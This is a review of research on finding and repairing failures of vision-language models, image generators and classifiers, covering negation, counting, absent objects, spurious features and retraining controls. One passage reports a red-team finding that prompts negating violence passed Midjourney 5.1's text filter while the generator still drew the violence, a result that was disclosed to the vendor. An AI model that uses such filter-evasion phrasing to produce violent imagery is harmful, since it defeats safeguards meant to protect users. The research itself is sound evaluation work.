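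Automatic pipelines can introduce errors in the reference answers. For example, some of VLTest's edits changed the correct answer. If a language model writes the reference answers and the tested model is closely related to it, both may make the same mistake, such as counting four books where there are five. The pipeline then marks the wrong answer as correct.

With a strong model, people can check the reported failures by hand, since the example produces only about 40 from 1,000 questions. They also have to check a random sample of the answers marked correct to find errors the judge missed.

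## Do failures found on one model occur in others?

Suppose a developer has confirmed that an image generator draws clouds when asked for a sky without clouds. If other generators with the same text encoder make the same mistake, the encoder is a likely cause. If a generator with a different encoder makes it too, the cause may be more general, such as training captions that rarely mention what a picture leaves out, or the difficulty of the task. But systems that share an encoder often also share training data, so the most informative comparisons are between models that differ in only one part.

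### From CLIP to pictures, videos and 3D scenes

MultiMon's caption pairs led to wrong pictures much more often than the baseline's. But Tong and colleagues pooled the results from four image generators, so it is unclear whether all four were equally affected.

For video and 3D, the team gives only examples. Shap-E, a 3D generator, put eight chairs at a dining table instead of four. VideoFusion, a video generator, showed a spinning turbine for "a wind turbine at rest". The team picked a wrong output from each pair to display, so the examples show that such errors occur but not how often. The turbine example also shows that the same confusion in the encoder can matter for a video generator but not for an image generator, because a turbine at rest and one in motion can look identical in a still picture.

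A mismatch between two models can be as harmful as a shared failure. Tong and colleagues wrote prompts that negate something violent. Midjourney 5.1's text filter let these prompts through, but the image generator ignored the negation and drew the violence. Writing the prompts took less than ten minutes in total, and the team informed Midjourney before publishing.

### Generators with other text encoders

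Tong and colleagues tested whether the failures extend beyond CLIP by trying 27 prompts on DeepFloyd, which uses the T5 text encoder, and on DALL-E 3, whose encoder is proprietary. They report that DeepFloyd failed on 70.8% of the prompts and DALL-E 3 on 69.3%. Neither percentage matches a whole number of prompts out of 27 (19 would be 70.4%), and they list the prompts but not the individual results. Even if the figures are roughly right, with only 27 prompts the true failure rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 52% to 84%.

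The prompts came from the figures in the first version of the paper, which showed failures of CLIP-based systems, and the team ran no ordinary prompts for comparison. Some of the test prompts, such as "a slightly tall building", are also hard to judge. The test is decent evidence that these failures aren't confined to CLIP, but it doesn't show how common they are in other models.

The team then repeated the whole search with T5 in place of CLIP. GPT-4 named eight failures, and T5 gave overly similar embeddings to an average of 77.3% of the new caption pairs based on these failures. Several of the failures match CLIP's, including negation, homonyms and swapped roles. Two others, confusing "he" with "they" and confusing times of day, occurred only with T5. (CLIP's "temporal differences" mostly concerned past, present and future events.) In the examples shown, the T5-based DeepFloyd got prompts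 involving these two failures wrong, while the CLIP-based Stable Diffusion XL got them right.

That contrast is better evidence about the encoder than a shared failure would be, because the mistakes changed when the encoder did. But the two generators also differ in other ways, and the team selected the examples.

Replacing only the encoder is a more direct test. In *NegT2IBench*, Elfatairy, Bravo and colleagues (2026) replaced the CLIP encoder in Stable Diffusion 1.5 with a version trained to handle negation. Accuracy on prompts with one negated statement was 44.1% before the change and 44.3% after. The two runs also differed in how strongly the prompt guided the picture, so the encoder wasn't the only difference. Still, the result is consistent with a warning by Tong and colleagues that most generators would need retraining to benefit from a repaired CLIP. A generator trained on the old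 embeddings may be unable to use a new distinction between "red" and "not red".

### DASH's images on other VLMs

*DASH* includes some of the most controlled comparisons. The search had collected real photographs in which PaliGemma or one of two LLaVA-NeXT models reported an absent object. The researchers then showed these photographs to six VLMs that had played no part in the search:

| VLM | Reported the absent object in DASH's images (average) | Reported the object when it was present |
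|---|---|---|
| Prismatic with CLIP | 60% | 83% |
| Prismatic with SigLIP | 43% | 77% |
| LLaVA-NeXT with Llama 3 | 31% | 81% |
| Qwen2-VL, 7 billion parameters | 19% | 85% |
| Qwen2-VL, 72 billion parameters | 18% | 85% |
| Llama 3.2-VL | 11% | 80% |

The two Prismatic models have the same language model but different image encoders, so the 17-point gap between them suggests that the encoder matters. Part of the gap may arise because the SigLIP version answers "yes" less readily, even when the object is there.

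The language model also affects how often these failures occur. Three versions of LLaVA-NeXT use the same image encoder with different language models. On the images that DASH found for PaliGemma with text queries, they wrongly answered "yes" 49%, 31% and 26% of the time. But making the language model ten times larger hardly changed the result for Qwen2-VL.

Sharing an encoder didn't clearly make two VLMs fail on the same images. With text queries, the images DASH found on PaliGemma, which uses SigLIP, made the SigLIP version of Prismatic fail 44% of the time and the CLIP version 60% of the time. If those images exploited flaws specific to SigLIP, they should have been especially hard for the SigLIP version. The gap was about as large for images found on the two CLIP-based LLaVA-NeXT models, so the CLIP version seems more prone to these failures in general. DASH retrieves similar images with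 CLIP, which may contribute to this by favouring images that CLIP distinguishes poorly.

### Why mined inputs look easier for other models

Each searched VLM is wrong on 100% of its own images because DASH discarded any that the model answered correctly, so any other model will look more robust by comparison. The 100% also depends partly on how the question is worded. When the researchers reworded it in 11 ways, the two searched LLaVA-NeXT models wrongly answered "yes" to about 82% and 79% of their own images, and PaliGemma to 72%.

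Searching in both directions helps to correct for the selection. For two models tested on the same pool of images,

$$\frac{P(B\text{ wrong}\mid A\text{ wrong})}{P(A\text{ wrong}\mid B\text{ wrong})}=\frac{P(B\text{ wrong})}{P(A\text{ wrong})}$$

Suppose model A gets 200 of 1,000 images wrong, model B gets 100 wrong, and they share 60 errors. Then 30% of A's failures transfer to B, and 60% of B's transfer to A. Dividing the first rate by the second gives 0.5, because B fails half as often as A.

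In DASH's text-query results, 39% of the images found for the Vicuna version of LLaVA-NeXT caused the same mistake in the Mistral version, and 67% of the images found for the Mistral version caused it in the Vicuna version. The ratio of these percentages suggests that the Vicuna version makes this mistake about 1.7 times as often. The search found about 2.1 times as many images for the Vicuna version, which is reasonably close to 1.7 given that the two searches didn't cover exactly the same photographs.

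Low transfer rates may be overstated, because some of the images contain the object. A human check found it in 5.2% of PaliGemma's images. If that share holds for all of DASH's images, a model like Llama 3.2-VL, which recognises present objects 80% of the time, would correctly answer "yes" to about 4% of them. More than a third of its 11% transfer rate may therefore be correct answers.

A smaller test, DASH-B, avoids this problem because two people checked every image. Qwen2-VL and Llama 3.2-VL had both been wrong on all 1,341 of its photographs without the object. GPT-4o-mini, which wasn't used to select them, was wrong on 23%, and PaliGemma2-3B was wrong on 59%. Some of these failures therefore occur in many VLMs, although the percentages aren't error rates on ordinary photographs.

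The cleanest way to compare models on a failure is to write new inputs from its description and test every model on all the valid ones.

### Skills that stay hard in larger VLMs

The reinforcement-learning study by Jain and colleagues takes a different approach and trains a new questioner against each VLM. The table shows how often three VLMs failed on some of the skills that a questioner with three billion parameters tested:

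| Skill | Qwen2.5-VL, 3 billion | Qwen2.5-VL, 7 billion | Qwen3-VL, 8 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sign recognition | 57.5% | 49.2% | 49.9% |
| Logo recognition | 56.6% | 48.6% | 49.3% |
| Label detection | 61.9% | 49.4% | 43.1% |
| Fine-grained difference detection | 58.2% | 44.4% | 12.2% |
| Adjacency relations | 51.4% | 46.3% | 16.4% |
| Recognising user interfaces | 56.6% | 60.9% | 23.5% |

Jain and colleagues conclude that greater capacity alone doesn't remove the failures on signs and logos. That may be true, but the models cover a small range of sizes, and the largest also belongs to a newer generation. The sharp improvements appear between the 7- and 8-billion-parameter models, which are nearly the same size, so better training or design probably explains more of the improvement than size does.

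The questions also differ from column to column, and a low failure rate can mean that the questioner missed the hard cases. With a larger questioner, Qwen3-VL's failure rate on user interfaces rose from 23.5% to 50.0%. Failure rates for signs and logos could instead be too high. If the judge also misreads small lettering, it will add false failures to those skills for every VLM, and the skills will look universally hard.

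### Negation, counting and quantifiers in 2026

Tests from 2026 show that image generators still miscount and often draw what a prompt excludes. Open VLMs still handle negated questions less reliably than positive ones.

Elfatairy and colleagues tested eleven set-ups of open image generators on prompts such as "a red cup" and "a non-red cup". Nine did worse on prompts with one negated statement than on prompts with one positive statement. For colours, average accuracy fell from 85.0% on positive prompts to 31.3% on negated ones. Naming a colour seems to make generators draw it even when the prompt negates it, since a generator that ignored colour words would often draw a non-red cup by chance.

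FLUX.2-dev did much better than the far older Stable Diffusion 1.5 on single positive statements, but not on single negated ones. Stable Diffusion 1.5, one of the systems in MultiMon's tests, got 36.1% of the positive statements right, and FLUX.2-dev got 76.3%. On the negated statements, Stable Diffusion 1.5 scored 44.1% and FLUX.2-dev scored 42.6%. The older model probably gets many of the negated statements right by accident, because it often fails to draw what the prompt mentions.

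In *T2I Models Rarely Invert Negation but Often Fail to Suppress Negated Concepts* (Gautam, Bharati and colleagues, 2026), people checked 600 pairs of pictures from two recent open generators, FLUX.2 and Qwen-Image-2512. The excluded thing was still visible in 87.3% of the pictures made from negated prompts. It appeared with the negated prompt but not with the positive one in only three pairs. The generators therefore mostly ignore the negation rather than reverse it.

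Closed generators were better, though far from perfect. Gautam and colleagues automatically scored the thing's presence in images from the positive and negated prompts, then subtracted the negated prompt's score from the positive prompt's. On identical prompts, the difference was 0.093 for GPT-Image-1.5 and averaged 0.027 for three open generators, out of a maximum of 1. These figures aren't success rates. Each score is the median from three models, one of which is CLIP, and CLIP's ratings hardly change when the thing disappears. People didn't check the closed generators' images, so their true failure rate is unknown. Midjourney v7, two major versions after the one in which Tong and colleagues found failures, did no better than the open generators on 228 prompts.

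*NumBench* (Wadhwa, Vatsa and colleagues, 2026) tested nine image-generation systems on counting. Its score falls as the detected count moves away from the requested one, so drawing four objects instead of six would earn about 0.67. On 243 prompts for fewer than ten objects, no system scored above 0.67. These scores overstate the problem somewhat, because the detected count is the sum of the detectors' confidence values. Six correctly drawn objects with a confidence of 0.8 each count as 4.8, so a perfect picture would score 0.8. OpenAI's pictures came from DALL-E 3 in early 2025, so they are weak evidence about its newer generators.

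Larger numbers are harder. In Wadhwa and colleagues' test, FLUX.2-dev scored 0.56 when asked for up to 25 objects of one kind and 0.37 when asked for 26 to 50. *Same Layout, Different Count* (2026) reports that, by human count, Qwen-Image drew exactly the right number in 21% of pictures when asked for 12 to 30 objects.

These tests use exact numbers, so they don't show whether current generators still confuse "few" with "many". A generator could draw 17 books when asked for 20 and still distinguish a full shelf from a nearly empty one.

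VLMs also have trouble with negation. Elfatairy and colleagues showed eight VLMs pictures and asked either "is the bench wooden?" or "is the bench non-wooden?" All eight agreed less with people when the question was negated. On a chance-corrected scale from 0 to 100, agreement fell from 74.3 to 66.5 for Qwen3-VL-32B and from 69.5 to 52.6 for InternVL3.5-38B. The test covered only open VLMs, so the strongest commercial ones may do better.

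Recognising what is missing from a picture is a related but separate skill, because a VLM could understand "without a guard" and still fail to mention that a guard is missing. In *Benchmarking MLLMs via Cognitive Expected Scene Graph for Safety-Critical Visual Negation Understanding*, Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked VLMs to describe absent safety features, such as a guard missing from an angle grinder, and reported that current models struggle.

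## Repairing models with the failures found

The obvious next step after finding a failure is to retrain the model on images that show it. Retraining also tests the description of the failure. If a classifier seems to fail on crayfish in nets, and training on such images removes the errors on new photographs of them, the description was probably right or close to it.

A successful repair can't show that the description of the failure was exact, because training on the described images can also improve results on related ones. In *HiBug2*, training on white, sitting teddy bears also helped with teddy bears that shared only one of those tags. A failed repair is even harder to interpret, because the description may be correct but the training images too few, or the model unable to pick up the relevant detail.

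### What a repair should be compared with

Extra training images often improve accuracy regardless of what they show, so the developer should train a second copy of the model on the same number of ordinary crayfish images. Suppose accuracy on crayfish in nets rises from 70% to 90% with the targeted images and to 82% with the ordinary ones. Targeting then accounts for only 8 of the 20 points gained.

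The model may also have memorised its training images, so the test needs new ones. These should preferably come from a different source, because two sets of photographs from the same search can be nearly identical.

A repaired model can score well on new images and still have a new fault. For example, a model that has learned to call everything in a net a crayfish will correctly label every crayfish in a net. The developer therefore also needs to test it on fish in nets, on empty nets, and on the tasks it could do before.

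### Repairs with real photographs

Gao and colleagues included all these checks when they repaired a large image classifier, ViT-H/14. They fine-tuned it on 20 photographs for each of 30 topics that people had found with AdaVision. The topics covered six kinds of object, such as bananas and brooms. For comparison, they fine-tuned another copy on 600 photographs from plain searches for the same six objects.

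| Test images | Before | After 600 ordinary photographs | After 600 AdaVision photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| New photographs of the 30 topics, same web collection | 72.6% | 82.5% | 91.2% |
| New photographs of the 30 topics, Google search | 76.7% | 82.9% | 90.6% |
| 19 control topics with other labels | 91.3% | 90.8% | 91.9% |
| ImageNet | 88.4% | 88.5% | 88.4% |

The control topics test whether the repair introduced new shortcuts. For example, the classifier often mistook lemons next to tea for consommé, so the researchers checked that it could still recognise consommé afterwards.

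Ordinary photographs produced 9.9 of the 18.6 points gained on the first test, so without that comparison the benefit of targeting would have looked about twice as large. Targeting still added a substantial 8.7 points on that test, and it added 7.7 points on the Google photographs.

However, the ordinary photographs were also much easier. In a related test, the original classifier failed on only 1.3% of the photographs from plain searches. Some of the advantage may therefore come from training on difficult images of any kind. Training on equally difficult photographs from unrelated topics would show how much the particular descriptions matter. The experiment also provides little evidence about automatic descriptions, because people chose and refined these topics.

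*HiBug2* tests repair with automatically chosen slices. Adding 500 images to a bear classifier's training data, with priority for the slices where it did worst, raised accuracy on a separate test set from 78.0% to 83.9%. Adding 500 random images raised it to 81.7%. In object detection, the main accuracy score rose from 65.1 to 68.3, but only to 65.5 with random images. Random data thus explains most of the gain for bears but very little of it for detection. An older version of the system with cruder tags reached 83.2% on the bears, so the exact wording of the slices seems to have mattered little there.

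The repair in *DASH* has no such control. The researchers fine-tuned PaliGemma to answer "no" to images that had made it report an absent object. For each object, they used 200 of these images and 400 that did show the object, which should keep the model from just answering "no" more often. Accuracy on DASH-B, their human-checked test, rose from 56.4% to 68.0%, and the model improved on images both with and without the object.

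None of the test images appeared in the training data, but both sets came from the same kind of search, so similar images may have ended up in each. The score on AMBER, an independent test of whether objects are present, rose by less, from 93.2% to 95.4%. The average captioning score fell slightly, from 101.0 to 99.2, as did accuracy on general visual questions, from 70.4% to 69.5%. Accuracy on POPE, an older test for absent objects, fell from 87.2% to 86.4%, but its labels are unreliable. When people checked 137 of PaliGemma's apparent false alarms on POPE, they found that the object was present in 25.5% of them.

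### Targeting and extra data in AuditDM

Liu and colleagues report the broadest gains. Their auditor produces questions and images on which a VLM's answers differ from those of other models, and training on these examples improved scores on all 16 benchmarks they tried.

The researchers fine-tuned PaliGemma2-3B separately for each of eight benchmarks. The auditor made one new example for every original training example, and the researchers filtered these and mixed them with the originals. On AI2D, which asks questions about diagrams, accuracy rose from 76.0% to 85.3%, slightly above the 84.6% scored by the 28-billion-parameter version. The smallest gain was 1.5 points, on locating objects in photographs. But the comparison models trained only on the original examples, so these results don't show how much of the gain came from targeting the model's failures and how much from having up to twice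 as much data. Each model was also fine-tuned for a single task, so its score on that task doesn't show whether it got worse at others.

For the other eight benchmarks, Liu and colleagues trained a single model, Gemma3-4B, without human labels, starting with 1.3 million images. The untrained auditor and copies saved at several stages of its training wrote questions and produced new images, and models supplied the answers. After fine-tuning Gemma on the resulting data, they trained a new auditor against the improved model and repeated the process once.

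Gemma's score on MMBench, a broad test of visual skills, rose from 67.6 to 75.0 according to the results table. The paper's introduction gives the new score as 73.8, which is probably a copying error, because the table lists 73.8 for the larger Gemma3-12B. None of the eight scores fell, which is some evidence that the repair didn't damage other abilities.

This time, Liu and colleagues ran a control in which they fine-tuned Gemma on the same starting images without the auditor. The original Gemma wrote questions for images that had none. The control's MMBench score rose only to 69.6. Across the seven benchmarks scored out of 100, the average gain was 0.9 points for the control and 5.6 for AuditDM. The choice of starting images therefore explains little of the improvement.

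The answers may explain much more, because AuditDM takes them from a group of other models, and training on them can transfer those models' knowledge. Liu and colleagues don't say where the answers to the control's new questions came from. If they came from Gemma, training on them could add little, if anything, to Gemma's knowledge. A fairer control would use ordinary questions answered by the same group of models. Some of AuditDM's own data came from the untrained auditor, so not all of it was aimed at known weaknesses.

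The researchers also tested the parts of the system separately, using PaliGemma2-3B with smaller input images:

| Added training data | General questions (GQA) | Locating objects (RefCOCO) | Diagrams (AI2D) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66.2 | 73.4 | 74.7 |
| New questions | 68.5 | fell | 78.2 |
| Newly generated pictures | 66.9 | fell | fell |
| Edited pictures | 67.2 | 74.6 | 76.3 |
| Best combination | 69.8 | 74.6 | 79.4 |

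"Fell" means performance dropped as the amount of generated data increased. New questions about existing images improved performance most on general questions and diagrams, while newly generated pictures helped on only one of the three tasks. Image generators draw diagrams badly, and a new picture has no reliable record of where its objects are. Edited pictures kept the target object in place, so they still worked for locating it.

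Benchmark averages also can't show whether the particular failures went away. For example, the auditor found that PaliGemma2-3B was poor at reading clocks, but a higher score on general questions doesn't mean the model can now read them. AuditDM looks promising as a way to improve models, though it takes a lot of computation. Training the auditor took 29 hours on 16 high-end graphics processors, and generating the data took another 63. The experiment is a much weaker test of the failure descriptions than Gao and colleagues' smaller one.

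### Correcting a classifier by rebalancing

Some repairs need no new images. *LADDER* looks for features that a classifier depends on too heavily, such as water behind a water bird, and rebalances the data so that those features no longer predict the answer.

A language model reads sentences that match the images the classifier gets right better than those it gets wrong, and proposes features that may explain the difference. An encoder then scores how well each held-out image fits each proposed feature, and the system marks the feature as present if the score corresponds to a probability above 0.5. For each feature, the system uses these marks to build a balanced dataset and retrains only the classifier's last layer on that dataset. This produces one version of the last layer per feature, and the system classifies each new image with the version whose feature fits the image best.

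The main measure is accuracy on the group where the classifier does worst:

| Images | Original classifier | Last layer retrained with human group labels | LADDER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Land and water birds | 69.1% | 88.2% | 91.4% |
| Chest X-rays | 60.3% | 70.5% | 76.2% |
| Mammograms (VinDr) | 45.6% | 68.1% | 82.5% |

In the mammograms, the classifier had treated calcium deposits as a sign of disease, so the difficult group consists of patients who have abnormalities but no deposits. LADDER's surprising advantage over human group labels may come from correcting several features at once, since the human labels cover only the known one.

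Retraining the last layer leaves the rest of the network unchanged, so a large improvement suggests that the earlier layers already represented the right features but the last layer gave them too little weight. The method can't restore details that the earlier layers have lost, or balance a dataset that contains no water birds on land.

### Correcting a classifier through text

Zhang, HaoChen and colleagues (2023), in *Diagnosing and Rectifying Vision Models using Language*, get around a lack of images by training on sentences. Their method, DrML, works for classifiers that take CLIP's image embeddings as input. Matching images and captions don't have the same embedding in CLIP, but the difference between them is roughly constant. If $x$ is an image's embedding, $y$ its caption's and $g$ the constant gap, then $x \approx y+g$, and a linear classifier with weights $w$ gives the image the score

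$$w\cdot x+b\approx w\cdot y+w\cdot g+b$$

The gap $g$ is the same for every image, so it doesn't help distinguish classes, and training tends to make its dot product with the classifier's weights, $w\cdot g$, close to zero. The classifier then gives an image and its caption nearly the same score. For instance, if an image is at (0.6, 0.5), its caption is at (0.6, −0.5) and the classifier uses only the first number, both get the same score.

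To repair a bird classifier, the researchers wrote descriptions of birds against the backgrounds where it failed and continued training it on the embeddings of these sentences. Accuracy on real photographs rose from 32.3% to 55.6% for water birds on land and from 65.2% to 82.7% for land birds on water. Accuracy on the other two groups changed by at most 1.5 points. A method that requires background labels for the training photographs did better on water birds on land, reaching 73.7%.

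Using text to diagnose a classifier can also lead developers to fix a weakness that doesn't exist. In a test with simple coloured shapes, DrML predicted from sentences that a classifier would get 50.4% of pink triangles right, but the classifier got 98.6% of the actual pictures right. The method also inherits CLIP's faults. If CLIP gives "a few books" and "many books" nearly the same embedding, a classifier trained on those sentences can't learn the difference.

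### From generated images to photographs

Generated images are an obvious source of training data for fixing a rare failure. In *SafeFix* (2025), a generator produces images with the attribute that causes errors, a VLM filters them, and the classifier trains on the remaining images together with the original data. The repair's success depends on how well the classifier's improvement on generated images transfers to photographs.

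In principle, a repair learned from generated pictures might not carry over to real ones at all. *When Does Training on Synthetic Data Provably Work?* constructs a classifier with an error rate of 0.5% on generated pictures and 99.25% on real ones. A network can distinguish the two kinds of picture, so it can learn to classify generated pictures correctly and real ones incorrectly. The study's ordinarily trained classifiers didn't behave this way, but a repair still needs a final test on real pictures, because no test on generated ones would reveal the problem.

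Results from 2025 and 2026 vary with how much of the image the generator's input specifies. Adamkiewicz and colleagues found that newer generators can produce worse training data when the prompt is only a class name, so a developer can't assume the newest generator is best for a repair.

Training on artificial images has worked better when the researchers controlled the property that mattered. In *Synthetic Stimuli, Real Gains*, Rizzoli, Alghisi and colleagues (2025) trained VLMs to identify where an object is in a picture. They used artificial images in which the answers were certain and the positions were evenly distributed, unlike in photographs, where people tend to put the subject in the middle. Performance on real COCO photographs improved by 13%, more than after fine-tuning on the full COCO training set. As few as 130 examples reduced common biases towards certain positions.

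Starting from real images also seems to help. *SynGallery* (2026) takes studio photographs of paintings from a catalogue and renders the paintings as they would look in a gallery, from several viewpoints, so the generator only has to supply the views the catalogue lacks. Training on 12,403 of these renders gave a score of 73.47 for recognising paintings, compared with 67.18 for the same number of studio photographs.

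*Generating Synthetic Wildlife Health Data from Camera Trap Imagery* (2026) takes a similar approach to sick animals, which are rare in photographs. The researchers altered real pictures to show signs of poor health and trained a classifier on 553 of the resulting images. On 70 real photographs, the classifier scored a sick animal higher than a healthy one about 85% of the time. The test included only 25 sick animals, so the true figure could plausibly be between 75% and 96%. The sick and healthy photographs also came from different sources, which may have made them easier to tell apart.

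These studies suggest repairing models by training them on minimally edited real photographs together with the original training data. AuditDM's results fit this, since edited pictures helped on more tasks than newly generated ones.

### Why a shared encoder is hard to repair

Repairing one classifier does not fix other systems that use the same encoder. Repairing the encoder may be more efficient, but it changes the embeddings that those systems were trained to use.

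Suppose an encoder gives both "a few books" and "many books" the embedding (1, 0), and after a repair it gives them (1, −0.3) and (1, 0.3). An image generator trained on the old embeddings had no chance to learn that a higher second coordinate should mean more books, because that coordinate never varied with the number of books during its training. The change may therefore have no effect on its images, or an unrelated one. This would explain why giving Stable Diffusion an encoder trained on negation hardly changed its accuracy on negated prompts.

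In *DASH*'s comparison of VLMs, the version with the SigLIP encoder reported absent objects less often than the version with CLIP, but each VLM was trained to use its own encoder. The difference therefore indicates what a developer might gain by rebuilding the system with another encoder. Simply swapping the encoder in an existing system could easily make it worse.

A developer can instead leave the encoder unchanged and train one system to make better use of the information it receives. This can work for a VLM that uses CLIP's patch vectors, if those vectors still contain the missing detail. But the developer then has to repair each system separately.

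Changing the encoder also means recomputing the embeddings stored for image search, because they came from the old encoder. A collection of five billion photographs would need five billion new embeddings. Developers would also have to retest every system that uses the encoder on the abilities it had before.

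## Failures that a search through language misses

A pipeline that depends on language finds a failure only if it proposes the failure, obtains pictures of it and judges the answers correctly.

Let $p$ be the chance that the language model proposes a given failure, $s$ the chance that the image source then supplies suitable pictures, and $r$ the chance that the judge recognises the wrong answers. If these chances are independent,

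$$P(\text{found})=p\,s\,r$$

If the language model proposes a given failure with probability 0.5, the image generator depicts it correctly with probability 0.6, and the judge recognizes it with probability 0.8, the pipeline finds 24% of the failures. A perfect judge would raise this only to 30%, while a language model that proposed every failure would double it to 48%. These probabilities are illustrative, because measuring them would require a complete list of a model's failures.

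### When the steps have the same blind spots

The chances of passing each step are probably not independent, because the models used in the steps were trained on similar text and images. In the main experiment by Jain and colleagues, the questioner, the model under test and the judge used for training all came from the Qwen family. A failure involving familiar things is likely to pass every step, while an unusual one may be hard to propose, illustrate and judge.

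Suppose half of a model's failures are familiar, with chances of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.95, and half are unfamiliar, with chances of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.65. The averages are still 0.5, 0.6 and 0.8, but the pipeline now finds 77% of the familiar failures and 2% of the unfamiliar ones, or 39% overall, up from 24%. Nearly all the failures it finds are familiar.

Repeating the search also helps less. If every failure had an independent 24% chance of being found in each run, ten runs would find 94% of them. With the familiar and unfamiliar halves, ten runs would find 59%. Runs after the first few would find hardly any new failures, and a developer might wrongly conclude that the list was almost complete.

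The model under test probably learned from similar data too, so its failures may be concentrated on the unfamiliar things that the other models also handle badly, which would lower the total. If 80% of the failures in the example were unfamiliar, the pipeline would find only 17%. One of the chances is close to zero in extreme cases, such as caption pairs that both encoders confuse or scenes that a generator can't draw.

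### Properties that captions leave out

Descriptions of images rarely mention properties that people can't see. For example, saving a photograph as a JPEG file discards fine detail, and a quality setting controls how much. Ramos, Stojnić and colleagues (2025), in *Processing and acquisition traces in visual encoders*, tested whether 47 image encoders encode such settings. They processed ImageNet photographs in different ways and trained a simple classifier to identify the processing from the embeddings alone. With the best CLIP-type encoders, it picked the right JPEG setting out of six more than 80% of the time. Embeddings also contained traces of the camera, even when the researchers covered 95% of each photograph.

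Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Invisible Shortcuts*, trace this sensitivity to the training data. In a large web collection, for example, photographs of football tend to have longer focal lengths than photographs of plots of land. To test this explanation, they linked each ImageNet class to its own JPEG setting and varied the strength of the link. The stronger the link, the more the trained models relied on compression. With strong links, accuracy fell on the original test photographs but rose on test photographs with the same link. A validation set processed like the training data would therefore hide the weakness.

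A captioner would probably describe heavily and lightly compressed photographs of a lemon in the same words. The phrase "JPEG compression" describes the difference well, so the difficulty is noticing it. A developer who thinks of compression can recompress labelled photographs and compare the error rates, without an image generator or a judge.

Exact shapes and positions are visible but often have no common name. Shahgir, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *VLMs Need Words*, marked a point in one photograph and had VLMs choose the matching point from four in another. Some points had familiar names, such as a bicycle's pedal, and others didn't, such as the joint between two tubes of its frame. When Qwen3-VL-8B reasoned in words, it matched 65.3% of the named points and 47.9% of the unnamed ones. Matching the points by comparing the model's internal representations gave 68.6% and 61.6%. The unnamed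 points were somewhat harder to match visually, but this explains less than half of the gap in the model's answers.

With random curved outlines, the same VLM was right 57.1% of the time when it answered directly and 37.7% when it reasoned in words first. It matched common shapes such as stars almost perfectly. Teaching a smaller VLM arbitrary names for the outlines raised its accuracy from 29.0% to between 62.8% and 86.0%, depending on the kind of name. Training the smaller VLM directly on the matching task gave 98.7% accuracy on new outlines of similar complexity, so VLMs can learn to compare shapes without names.

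A VLM that serves as a judge may well have the same difficulty. Shahgir and colleagues avoided this problem by generating the outlines themselves, so they knew the right answers. Their work also shows that language can describe a group whose members have no names, since "parts without a common name" is a testable failure hypothesis.

Failures in expert fields are difficult to find because the important properties may appear only in specialist vocabulary. *LADDER* uses radiologists' reports to find weaknesses in X-ray classifiers, which works for properties the reports mention, such as chest tubes. If radiologists leave out a property because it doesn't affect the diagnosis, the language model has no text describing it.

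### Finding groups before describing them

Other failures are easy to describe once someone has seen them, but so specific that a language model is unlikely to propose them. One alternative is to find a group of failing inputs first and describe it afterward.

Yu and colleagues do this with manifold compactness, their measure of coherence based on links between neighbouring images. The idea is that images of related things form connected regions in an embedding space, even if the regions have irregular shapes. If $q_{ij}$ is 1 when image $j$ is among the $k$ nearest neighbours of image $i$ and 0 otherwise, the compactness of a group $S$ is

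$$MC(S)=\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{i,j\in S} q_{ij}$$

If each image in a group of three has the other two among its neighbours, there are six links and the compactness is 2. If the three images have no links to each other, the compactness is 0.

To find a group that is both coherent and difficult for the model, the program gives every image a weight $w_i$ between 0 and 1 and maximises

$$\sum_i w_i\,l_i+\lambda\sum_{i,j}w_i\,w_j\,q_{ij}$$

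where $l_i$ is the model's loss on image $i$ and $\lambda$ sets the importance of coherence. The weights can add up to at most a chosen share of the dataset, and the images with the highest weights form the group. To find another group, the program removes these images and searches again.

The method needs only the losses, so it also works for object detectors. The table gives accuracy for faces and X-rays, and average precision, a standard detection score, for road scenes:

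| Images | Whole category | Group found | What the group's images had in common |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blond people | 76.4% | 33.8% | Men |
| People who aren't blond | 98.2% | 75.7% | Women in vintage-style pictures |
| X-rays of ill patients | 45.5% | 31.5% | Frontal view |
| X-rays of healthy patients | 91.0% | 63.3% | Left side view |
| Pedestrians | 71.4% | 53.8% | Night |
| Traffic lights | 69.2% | 57.3% | Night |

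All six groups have short, ordinary descriptions, so the examples don't show that the method finds failures that language can't describe. When Yu and colleagues applied it to toxic comments, they even had ChatGPT describe what set the group apart. A language model would almost certainly suggest night as a difficulty for a driving system, but it might not suggest vintage-style pictures as one for a hair colour classifier.

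Finding a group also doesn't explain why the model fails on it. The side view may make healthy lungs harder to assess, or it may be common among patients who differ in some other way.

The search also depends on the embeddings, which Yu and colleagues computed with CLIP. Since CLIP-type encoders are sensitive to JPEG compression, the program could in principle return a group of heavily compressed photographs. A person might see nothing in common among them and dismiss a real failure as incoherent.

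### Searching a model's internal features

A sparse autoencoder offers a more detailed view of an embedding. It converts the embedding $z$ into a much longer list $h$, in which most numbers are zero, and then reconstructs the embedding as $\hat z$. Training minimises

$$\lVert \hat z-z\rVert^2+\lambda\lVert h\rVert_1$$

so the list has to preserve the information while using few large entries. Each position in the list is a feature, and a person can interpret it by looking at the images that activate it most strongly.

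In *ConceptScope*, Choi, Lim and colleagues (2025) trained a sparse autoencoder on CLIP's embeddings and looked for features that often accompany a class but aren't needed to recognise it. GPT-4o named the features for human readers, but the search didn't use the names.

Choi and colleagues also compared how well single features and captions from two VLMs identify labelled properties. For textures, the features had an average F1 score of 0.57, while the captions scored 0.38 and 0.40, partly because they often used a general word such as "pattern" for a dotted pattern. Part of the features' advantage may come from tuning, because the researchers used labelled examples to choose the best feature and threshold for each property. On human actions, the better captioner scored slightly higher than the features.

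In a test with known links between objects and their settings, 73% to 74% of the top ten images that ConceptScope retrieved showed the right setting, compared with 24% for Domino and 60% to 67% for the best other method. ConceptScope also found links that nobody had labelled, such as that mannequins often appear in ImageNet's pictures of necklaces. Like the vintage-style pictures, these links are easy to describe. They are patterns in the training data, so a developer would still have to check whether a classifier fails on necklaces without a mannequin.

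Ma, Liu and Zhu (2026) come closer to finding failures that have no name. In *FailSAE*, they trained a sparse autoencoder to help predict when CLIP would misclassify an image. Among the 1,000 most often active features, 297 were ambiguous or related to style when CLIP was right, compared with 414 when it misclassified an unaltered image. Human evaluators examined 2,458 of the most strongly activated features and found a consistent class of object for only 25.5%.

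The remaining features may still be possible to describe. For example, a feature for black-and-white photographs would fail the evaluators' test because such photographs can show anything. Ma and colleagues also predicted individual errors and didn't compare their features with the results of a language-based search.

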